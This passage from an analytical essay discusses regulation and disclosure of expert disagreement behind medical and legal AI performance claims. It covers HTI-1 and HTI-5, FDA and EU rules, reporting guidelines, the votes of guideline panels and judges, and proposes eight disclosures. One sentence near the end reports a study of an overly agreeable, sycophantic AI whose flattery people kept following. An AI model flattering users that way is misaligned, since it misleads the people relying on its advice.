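But the FDA's system for health claims on food would be hard to apply to medical AI. A health claim links one substance to one disease, and the FDA can read the studies on it. A medical chatbot answers questions about thousands of conditions, so a single statement about how much doctors agree would average over both settled and disputed subjects. The evidence about green tea also changes slowly, while a vendor may replace its model within months. And no agency reviews the wording of these qualifiers for AI, so each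 vendor would choose its own.

The disagreements also differ in kind. More research could settle whether green tea prevents cancer, but not how much risk a doctor should accept to spare a patient an unnecessary hospital visit. An accurate qualifier for a dispute about risk would have to name the choice the vendor made, for instance that its AI sends people to hospital more readily than many doctors would. "The evidence is inconclusive" would misdescribe that dispute.

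Consumers may also misread qualifiers. Experiments, some by FDA researchers, found that people had trouble telling strong evidence from weak by the wording alone. A vendor could reduce this problem by using numbers, though a patient may still not know whether it is a lot for one doctor in five to disagree.

Britain's advertising code deals with the issue more directly. The code, which the Committee of Advertising Practice writes and the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, much as the FTC does. It also forbids them to suggest that a claim is universally accepted if there is a significant division of informed or scientific opinion. So a vendor whose chatbot followed the American Academy of Pediatrics on COVID-19 vaccines could not advertise that the chatbot gives "the advice all doctors agree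 on", but could advertise that it follows the Academy. The Authority is a self-regulatory body and relies mostly on publicity and on media companies refusing advertisements that break the code. The rule also doesn't cover a vendor that writes only "validated by clinicians" and lets readers assume that the clinicians agreed, unless the Authority decides that the phrase implies agreement.

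## What must vendors already disclose about the experts behind a system?

None of the main US and EU rules on medical or legal AI requires vendors to publish the views of dissenting experts. Several require or encourage vendors to disclose some information about who built a system and what sources it was built from. The clearest request for an agreement rate comes from a voluntary guideline for research papers, which doesn't bind companies writing advertisements. The US rule with the strongest requirement to show where a medical recommendation came from will lose that requirement on 28 December 2026.

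### The US model card and its removal

In January 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services published the HTI-1 rule. It covers companies that sell federally certified electronic health record software, which 96% of US hospitals reported having in 2021. From January 2025, the software had to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about the decision-support tools supplied with it. People often call this set of facts a model card.

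For tools based on published evidence, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, requires a citation to the research or guideline and the name of the developer who translated it into software (*Decision support interventions*, 2025). Documentation for the rule from the software company Health Samurai, *source attributes*, also lists who funded the work, when the tool or its source was released or revised, and whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or sex.

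These items come close to rule provenance, meaning who wrote a rule, from which source, on what date and for which place or client. A hospital could learn, for example, that a blood-pressure alert used the cardiologists' guideline, but not who chose it over the family physicians' looser one, or why.

Predictive tools, which learn patterns from data, had a longer list of 31 attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks and training data, and how the developer validated and monitored it. The list did not include how often experts agreed with each other, so a card could report how often a sepsis alert matched the doctors' majority verdict without reporting how often the doctors agreed.

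The duty also depended on who supplied the tool. It did not cover a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT Health, even if the chatbot gave advice on the same condition as an alert in a hospital's records system.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes for both kinds of tool. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. ONC had once estimated that greater transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis tools, but it now found no evidence of such benefits. Developers of health records had also complained that the rule burdened them but not other technology companies.

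The lack of evidence about use is a weak argument for removing the cards, because hospitals had had them for less than a year and had no reason to announce that they had consulted one before buying a tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the cards' main readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. The California Department of Justice (2026) called the change "a step backwards for accountability, transparency, and explainability". The developers' complaint of unequal treatment is stronger, but it could equally justify extending the duty to other companies. ONC replied that its legal authority was too limited to treat similar products alike.

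*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 requirements and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. The final rule does drop the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it eliminates the paragraphs on source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the main effective date as 28 December.

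Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small clinic has less bargaining power, and a patient has no such contract. The hospital would also have to add its own question about expert agreement, since the federal list never had one.

Medicare's pilot of AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance shows why such records matter. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for government records. But the records compare the AI only with its reviewers, so they don't show how often two reviewers would have decided the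 same request differently.

### Can a clinician check the reasons?

The FDA approaches disclosure through the definition of a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can avoid regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

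To help vendors meet this condition, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of validation. The 2022 version gave an expert panel as an example of a method a vendor might describe. A vendor following this advice might therefore disclose that it used a panel, but the FDA did not specifically ask for the panel's agreement rate or its members' objections.

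The condition works best when a recommendation rests on a published source. If an AI suggests a second blood-pressure drug and cites the cardiology guideline, the doctor can read it and compare it with the family physicians' guideline, which isn't possible if the AI refers only to "our physician panel". If the model was trained on doctors' ratings, even a citation may not fully explain the recommendation. The guideline may support the advice, but the model may have chosen that guideline because its raters preferred stricter treatment.

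Expert disagreement matters more under the 2026 version. The FDA previously expected software to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors may disagree about whether only one option is appropriate. The guidance sets no required level of agreement, so a vendor could treat its own panel's majority view as the only appropriate option.

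The guidance is not binding. A vendor that doesn't want to explain its system can instead accept regulation as a device. The exemption also covers only advice to professionals, so a vendor can't use it for a chatbot that advises patients.

The FDA has asked more directly about disagreement when the AI is a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommended that companies using clinicians' judgments as a reference standard explain how they combined those judgments and assess how much the clinicians varied. A company that followed this advice would have to confront most of the problems with majority votes and senior adjudicators. But it would give the information to the FDA in its application to sell the device, and a hospital or patient might never see it.

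### The EU's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy those systems. The instructions will have to include the provider's identity, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, its known risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, providers will also have to describe the training and testing data and how the system performs for particular groups of people.

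An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including AI that triages patients for emergency care. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Many health chatbots may fall into neither group if their makers don't intend them for a medical purpose.

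A provider need not state in the instructions how many experts an accuracy figure is based on or how often they agreed. If its system always followed the majority of a divided panel, the provider could therefore report 100% accuracy. It would have to name its measure of accuracy, which might alert a careful buyer, but "agreement with expert consensus" would not reveal that the experts had disagreed.

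A hospital could argue that the Act already requires more. Under its general rule, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts agreed, so a regulator could reasonably expect the instructions to include the agreement rate. But the Act doesn't list it, and the duties aren't yet in force, so regulators may not read the rule this way.

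Providers must keep more detail in their technical documentation, including where the data came from and how they labelled it. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the Act gives hospitals no general right to see it. Even a full description of the labelling procedure could omit why some experts disagreed.

### Voluntary forms

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, offers a voluntary model card that vendors fill in themselves and that covers much of the same information as HTI-1. The card has a place to list the people consulted during design, such as patients and clinicians, so it could support a participation claim. A vendor could also report an agreement rate when describing its validation, but the card has no separate field for one. HTI-5 doesn't affect the card directly, although vendors may have less reason to complete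 it once the federal duty ends.

TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline that Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 for health studies that use large language models, contains the most demanding requests. If people labelled the data, researchers should report the number of labellers, their backgrounds, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, and the "inter-annotator agreement". If judging the model's output requires subjective interpretation, researchers should also report the assessors' qualifications, instructions and "inter-assessor agreement".

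These items would fill many of the gaps in vendors' claims. For its 99.6% figure, OpenAI would have to report who rated the responses, what instructions the raters followed, how often they agreed, and whether more than one physician rated each response. Hayat and colleagues would have to report how often the people who checked Doctronic's model grader agreed with one another.

An overall agreement rate can still hide the subjects on which experts disagree. Suppose six in seven test questions concern colds and the rest concern suicide. If experts agree on 95% of the cold questions and 60% of the suicide questions, their overall rate is 90%. TRIPOD-LLM doesn't specifically call for researchers to publish the minority's reasons, so a paper could follow it without explaining why experts disagreed on 40% of the suicide questions.

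CHART, published in several medical journals in 2025, is a narrower guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it should identify the exact model and prompts, define the reference standard for a successful answer and describe how they evaluated the chatbot's responses. A good description would cover the raters and how they resolved disagreements.

Both guidelines are for researchers. A journal can require authors to complete a checklist before publication, but it can't require one from a company that puts a percentage on its home page. A vendor that followed TRIPOD-LLM in a published study could still leave the agreement rate out of its advertising.

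### In law, the lawyer has to ask

No US rule comparable to HTI-1 makes legal AI vendors disclose who wrote their rubrics or reference answers. The duties fall mainly on the lawyers who use the tools. The American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limits, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They also remain responsible for protecting clients' confidences, for what they tell courts and for supervising the work.

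The opinion allows some reliance on testing. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all after checking the tool's summaries of a smaller sample and finding them accurate. This test has an advantage over a vendor's benchmark because it measures the tool against the judgment of the lawyer responsible for the work. It can't show whether other lawyers would agree, but clients have usually hired that lawyer for his or her own judgment.

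Another passage, which vendors can exploit more easily, says that a tool designed specifically for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it justifies relying on the results. It is sensible for lawyers to check less because of past experience with a tool, but not because it is labeled "built by lawyers."

The opinion interprets the association's model rules, but each state sets the rules that bind its own lawyers. Later opinions from Texas (Opinion 705) and Oregon (Formal Opinion 2025-205), both issued in February 2025, also address what lawyers must do when they use AI. A lawyer following this guidance can ask a vendor how many attorneys reviewed each reference answer and how many objected, but the ethics rules don't oblige the vendor to reply.

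Some more general laws do bind vendors. Advertising law prohibits deceptive claims. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and the types of labels in it. A legal vendor could meet the label requirement by stating that its data included quality ratings, without stating whether three lawyers or 300 supplied them. In the EU, AI that helps courts research and interpret the law counts as high-risk, so from December 2027 its providers will have to supply instructions for use. A similar tool for a law firm generally won't count as high-risk.

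| Rule or standard | Force | Who wrote the rules? | How far did experts agree? | What did dissenters hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Binding on certified health-record vendors until 28 December 2026 | Partly: developer and cited source | No | No |
| HTI-5 | Final; removes the source attributes | No | No | No |
| FDA decision-support guidance, 2026 | Recommendations for avoiding device regulation | Partly: methods and data | No | No |
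| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Recommendations for applications to the FDA | Partly: how clinicians set the reference standard | Yes, to the FDA | No |
| EU AI Act instructions for use | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider's identity only | Not listed | No |
| Coalition for Health AI model card | Voluntary | Partly: people consulted | No separate field | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Voluntary, for research papers | Partly: labellers' and assessors' backgrounds | Yes | No |
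| CHART | Voluntary, for research papers | Partly: the reference standard | Only through the account of the evaluation | No |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advice to lawyers, not vendors | No | No | No |

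## Which disclosures about rules and dissent would make the claim honest?

Medicine already has a standard for reporting disagreement among the experts who write treatment guidelines. Under the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a panel should describe and explain any differences of opinion about each recommendation, and explain what part values, opinion and clinical experience played. Experts who write an AI vendor's rubric make similar decisions, so the vendor could report their disagreements in the same way.

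### How medical panels record their votes

Guideline panels have often failed to disclose dissent. HMP Global Learning Network's *IOM Standards and Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that guidelines in a random sample from 2006 to 2011 rarely described differences of opinion. Those guidelines are too old to show whether the 2011 standard changed anything.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a group of more than 50 experts, shows how a panel can do better. It used GRADE, a system for rating evidence and labelling recommendations strong or weak. *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues, 2008) describes how members voted when discussion failed. The panel recommended a treatment only if at least 50% favoured it and fewer than 20% preferred the alternative. It called a recommendation strong only if at least 70% endorsed it as strong.

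The votes changed the guideline. A subcommittee had proposed strong recommendations on steroids for septic shock, but the full panel clearly preferred weak ones. On preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators, the panel made no recommendation because equal numbers voted for and against and many were undecided. A weak recommendation means most patients would want the treatment but many would not. Rubrics could also distinguish between strong and weak recommendations, so that an answer loses few or no points for failing a criterion that many experts consider optional.

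Panels also define consensus differently. If 78% of a panel supports an item, that is "consensus" under the rules of Germany's association of medical societies, AWMF (2012). In a US guideline on a fungal infection, *Infection prevention and control of Candida auris in pediatric settings*, it would be only a "majority opinion". It would also miss the 80% threshold that researchers used when they wrote ACCORD, a checklist for reporting how a panel reached agreement. A vendor that advertises "physician consensus" should therefore set its threshold before the vote and publish it. Many medical panels don't set theirs in advance either. *Consensus methods in patellofemoral pain*, a review of expert statements on a knee condition, found that only 45% did.

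*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items that researchers should report. These include how organisers chose the panel, what incentives they offered, what the funder did, and which of the items put to the panel they changed or removed, when and why. The checklist doesn't ask for outvoted members' reasons, so a paper could satisfy it without reporting them.

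However, the researchers were open about their own disagreement. Support for an item on patient involvement was 87.5%, 73.1% and 76.0% in three rounds of voting, so it failed. The project's 11-member steering committee then unanimously restored it and published the votes, some of the objections and its own reasons. This gives readers who think the committee was wrong to overrule the panel enough information to challenge the decision.

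Early votes matter because discussion can make disagreement disappear. A European society of jaw surgeons asked 22 members to vote on draft recommendations that a more uniform German panel of nine had largely agreed on. The 22 disagreed considerably in an anonymous vote, then met and unanimously approved a revised version. *The ESTMJS (European Society of Temporomandibular Joint Surgeons) Consensus and Evidence-Based Recommendations* acknowledges that peer pressure may have influenced them. Good arguments may also have persuaded them, but a reader who saw only the final vote wouldn't know they had disagreed.

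The AWMF rules for German guidelines also let a medical society that can't support a recommendation write a concrete alternative, with reasons, to be published in the guideline. The German guideline *Sports Preparticipation Evaluation for Healthy Adults* gave dissenting societies this option. A Chinese team writing recommendations on childhood tics plans to go further and publish a log of every vote, according to its *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*.

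### What judges publish when they disagree

Courts have more experience with published dissent than medicine does. A dissenting judge disagrees with the majority's result and explains why, while a concurring judge accepts the result but gives different reasons. *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States* (Raffaelli, 2012) found that 20 of the 27 countries then in the European Union allowed judges on their highest courts to publish such opinions in at least some cases. The EU's Court of Justice did not allow them.

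A court can publish dissents and still give one answer. According to Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, the US Supreme Court was unanimous in only 42% of its opinions that term. Lower courts still had one ruling to follow in each case. An AI can likewise give a patient one recommendation while its vendor publishes the objections elsewhere.

Professionals testing an AI can approve the same answer for different reasons, as judges do when one writes a concurring opinion. Two doctors might both pass an answer that sends a patient to hospital, one because of the chest pain and the other because the patient lives alone. They would disagree about the next patient with chest pain who lives with family, and a vendor that records only their votes will miss that disagreement.

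### What dataset creators record about annotators

AI researchers have their own forms for documenting the people who label data. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed describing annotators' backgrounds, including relevant training. Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) includes questions about who collected the data, how much they earned and whether the creators kept the raw data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz and colleagues, adds questions about patterns of disagreement and how individual answers became the final labels.

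These forms suit expert panels well, since a physician who marks a criterion as met is annotating data. But the forms are meant for people who will use a dataset, and few patients will read a datasheet, so a vendor needs a shorter version for its advertising.

### Eight disclosures

The list below combines the practices of guideline panels, courts and dataset creators. Each item prevents a particular misreading of a claim.

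| Disclosure | False inference it prevents | Claims that need it | In a short advertisement | On a linked page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who the experts were and how the vendor chose them | "Doctors in general think this" | All four | Profession and number of experts per answer | Specialties, places, invitations, refusals and removals |
| 2. Pay and ties to the vendor | "The experts are independent" | All four | Employment or shares | Fees and other ties |
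| 3. Source, date and jurisdiction of each rule | "The profession has one current rule" | Standard claims; any claim that uses a rubric | Name and date of the standard, for a standard claim | Full list of sources |
| 4. Votes before adjudication | "The experts agreed" | Concordance, superiority, standard | Share of answers on which experts disagreed | Votes on each item |
| 5. Adjudication rule | "The official answer was the only one" | Concordance, superiority, standard | Not needed | The rule, its threshold and who decided |
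| 6. Contested items and the minority's reasons | "The dissenters made mistakes" or "they disagreed only about style" | Concordance, superiority, standard | Any serious safety objection | Summary of each dispute |
| 7. Results with and without contested items | "A higher score means fewer mistakes" | Concordance, superiority, standard | Not needed | Both scores |
| 8. What the experts did not review | "Their approval covers the whole product" | All four | The most important gap | Untested subjects, users and versions |

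A participation claim needs the fewest disclosures because it is not a claim about quality. "Built with physicians" would be honest if the vendor disclosed that it paid the physicians and that they did not check every answer. If the vendor also called the product safe, it would need to disclose the votes too.

Disclosing panel members' pay and ties to the vendor is especially important because a vendor's panel can't meet medicine's usual standard of independence. Under the Institute of Medicine standards, people with conflicts of interest should be a minority of a guideline panel, none should chair it, and funders should have no role. An AI vendor typically funds its panel, chooses the members and decides what to do when they disagree. The panel's work can still have value, but readers should know about these arrangements.

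Excluding contested items can reverse a ranking. Suppose a panel agrees on 80 of 100 items and splits on 20. Product Alpha matches the official answer on 76 of the agreed items and 18 of the contested ones, for a score of 94%. Product Beta matches it on all 80 agreed items but only 10 contested ones, for 90%. Without the contested items, Alpha scores 95% and Beta 100%. A buyer who cares most about avoiding clear mistakes should choose Beta, although Alpha has the higher published score.

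The vendor should still publish both scores, because contested items often matter. If all 20 contested items concern suicide, a buyer will want to know which side the product's answers favor, and a score that leaves those items out would hide that.

### Two claims rewritten

OpenAI says that physicians rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses as safe and accurate. With the minimum disclosures, the advertisement might read:

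> In a test of 6,924 conversations from physicians' daily work, physicians rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. **[Number]** physicians rated each response, and they disagreed on **[percentage]** of responses. OpenAI's physician advisers, **[paid or unpaid]**, did the testing. They did not review **[subjects or uses]**.

The legal example is Harvey's 2024 claim that its models produced "74% of a final, expert lawyer-quality work product":

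> In 2024, Harvey's models earned an average of 74% of the available points, after deductions, on Harvey's own test, which former large-firm lawyers on its staff wrote. **[Number]** other lawyers reviewed each criterion and objected to **[percentage]**. The test covers litigation and transactional work but not **[other work]**.

The rewritten legal claim drops "lawyer-quality", which a share of rubric points can't support. The linked pages would begin like this, where "blank" means that the vendor did not give the fact alongside the claim:

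| Disclosure | ChatGPT for Clinicians, 99.6% | BigLaw Bench, 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and selection | Physician advisers; number, specialties and selection blank | Former large-firm lawyers; number and selection blank |
| Pay and ties | Advisers to OpenAI; pay blank | Authors worked for Harvey; reviewers' ties blank |
| Source, date and jurisdiction of rules | Definitions of "safe" and "accurate" blank | Harvey's own criteria, 2024; sources and jurisdiction blank |
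| Votes before adjudication | Blank | Blank |
| Adjudication rule | Blank | Other legal experts reviewed the rubrics; rule for objections blank |
| Contested items and reasons | Blank | Blank |
| Results without contested items | Blank | Blank |
| What the experts did not review | Blank; the test included care, documentation and research | Blank; the tasks covered litigation and transactional work |

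Yang and colleagues report that other experts reviewed Harvey's rubrics. They also measured how consistently lawyers apply those rubrics, but they used different lawyers and only 30 of the tasks, so their result can't substitute for the consistency figure that Harvey doesn't report.

The facts left blank may be favorable to the vendor. For example, if three physicians independently rated every response and disagreed on only 1%, filling in the blanks would strengthen OpenAI's claim. A hospital or law firm could send the vendor the form and ask it to complete the rest.

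### Would readers trust the product less?

Vendors have some reason to fear that disclosing dissent would put people off. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. This suggests that audiences may respond better to "three of 20 physicians disagreed" than to "physicians are divided", although the review did not test AI advertisements.

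Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied the European and Inter-American courts of human rights. In *The dilemma of dissent*, Naurin reports that governments are significantly less likely to comply with these courts' judgments when judges publish dissents. The dissents may not explain the whole difference, because cases that divide judges are probably also ones that governments feel strongly about. As an example of what dissent can achieve, Naurin cites Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in the *Ledbetter* equal pay case, after which the US Congress took only two years to change the law.

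Readers seem to consider who is disagreeing. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 320 people read articles containing a scientist's claim followed by an objection. Participants trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the objector lacked relevant expertise. That supports disclosing a dissenter's specialty. However, every article included an objection, so the experiments can't show how much participants would have trusted the scientist without one.

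Documentation can also raise trust. In an experiment with 430 people, Chen and Sundar (*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, 2023) found that users who saw accurately labelled training data considered the data more credible and trusted the AI more. This effect disappeared when the system showed racial bias. A vendor with a good panel may therefore gain from describing it, but only if the product doesn't visibly fail.

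Changing what people do is harder. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an overly agreeable AI. Explicit warnings about this reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust, but had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. A plain label stating that it was an AI did not significantly change trust. These warnings concerned flattery rather than disagreement among experts, but a vendor still shouldn't assume that a line about dissent will protect a patient from a bad answer.

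Disclosing dissent could also put a vendor at a competitive disadvantage. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trust individuals and organisations less when they disclose their use of AI, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026). If disclosing dissent has a similar effect, a vendor that reports its physicians disagreed on 20% of answers could lose sales to one that never measured disagreement. This is the best argument for a rule requiring all vendors to disclose dissent, because no vendor would then lose customers by being the only one to do so.

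### Secrets, privacy and cost

A vendor can publish the number of experts, their votes and the adjudication rule without publishing any test questions. It can also describe a dispute in general terms, such as "two of five doctors wanted a same-day appointment for a rash with fever". Harvey kept most of BigLaw Bench private but let researchers release 30 of its 100 tasks with their rubrics. Vendors could object that their rubrics are trade secrets, and some secrecy would remain justified. Developers could train models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and a rubric built from one client's negotiating positions could help the other side in a deal.

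Disclosing disagreement need not compromise experts' privacy, because readers don't need to know who cast each vote. The sepsis panel voted anonymously so that members could speak freely. OpenAI named HealthBench's physicians but released their verdicts under anonymous numbers, as Borgohain and Mariathas describe. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers who study meaning, authors could attach uncensored dissents with or without their names, and every dissenter chose to be named.

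Those researchers had less to lose than a doctor who hopes for more paid work from a vendor. Raffaelli reports a similar argument for secret voting by judges whose reappointment depends on the government. Anonymity is therefore a sensible default for AI panels, as long as experts can choose to publish their objections under their own names. Anonymity may not be enough for very small panels, so the vendor should combine results from several of them.

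Cost is a more serious objection for small firms, but they can measure disagreement on a sample. At the typical pace of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, a second lawyer could score 100 documents in about eight hours. The researchers valued the time of lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large firms at $1,000, so the scoring would cost between about $980 and $7,800. If the two lawyers disagreed on 20 documents, the true disagreement rate would probably be between 12% and 28%.

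That sample is accurate enough for an advertisement but too small to find a rare and dangerous dispute. Recording the minority's reasons would take more work. Jaeschke and colleagues report that each vote took under two minutes once the panel had agreed on the question and heard the evidence, but that wording the question was the hardest part. A small firm that can't afford any of this can still claim that professionals took part and say that it has not measured their agreement.

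### Too much information, and the wrong kind of dissent

A patient with chest pain will not read eight disclosures, and shouldn't have to. An advertisement needs at least two or three sentences of disclosure, though even those may have little effect on someone in a hurry. The linked page is mainly for hospital buyers, law firms, journalists and regulators, who can act for people who never open it. This limits its value for consumer products, which often have no professional buyer to read it. Mentioning a serious dispute in the answer it affects would serve a patient better.

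Publishing dissent can also make a weak objection look important. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave all participants a full count of the experts on each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. Printing one majority reason beside one minority reason could mislead readers in the same way when the vote was 19 to one.

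For this reason, an advertisement should give the split as a number and leave the arguments to the linked page. The vendor should also require dissenters to give reasons, as the AWMF does by asking a dissenting society for a concrete alternative. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*, a guide to running expert surveys, lists several causes of lasting disagreement, including different values, conflicts of interest and badly worded items. A vendor could sort objections by similar causes. It should let dissenters correct mistaken votes, record each change, and publish any objection that reflects a lower tolerance for risk. If an objection contradicts strong evidence, the vendor should say so and cite the evidence.

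The weakness of this approach is that the vendor has an interest in calling every objection a mistake. Dissenters should therefore see how the vendor has classified their objections and be able to reply. The vendor also shouldn't dismiss an objection just because few experts share it.

A vendor can also make every disclosure and still choose an agreeable panel and easy questions. If buyers start to reward low dissent, more vendors will do this. Publishing recruitment figures would help. Gattrell and colleagues report that they invited 133 people, 72 agreed to take part and 51 completed the last round. Similar figures from a vendor would show whether many experts left or were removed, but not whether the vendor avoided inviting likely critics. The jaw surgeons' experience suggests that giving the same items to a broader panel, not chosen by the vendor, would be a better check.

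### Who could check the disclosures?

Outside researchers could check HealthBench and BigLaw Bench because OpenAI and Harvey gave them the data. Releasing anonymous votes is probably the easiest way for a vendor to let others verify its claim, but they still couldn't see which experts the vendor never invited or which votes it deleted before release.

An auditor could look for those by inspecting contracts, invitations and the original voting records. In a similar proposal for medical guidelines, the Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that the US health secretary set up a public–private body to certify, on request, whether an organisation's procedures met the standards. For AI, such a body could confirm that a vendor followed its stated adjudication rule without itself deciding which doctors were right. It would need stable funding, which is hard to secure. The federal clearinghouse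 that listed medical guidelines closed in 2018 when its money ran out. If vendors paid the auditor instead, the auditor would have a reason to please them.

Professional bodies are better placed to provide a second panel. A medical society could draw reviewers at random from its members, and a bar association could do the same for lawyers in one state. These bodies have their own interests, particularly if they see AI as competition, so they should publish their reviewers' votes too.

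The experts can check whether a vendor has described their work fairly. Before publication, the vendor could show each expert the claim, their recorded votes and its summary of their objections. Its contracts should let them say publicly if they think the summary is wrong.
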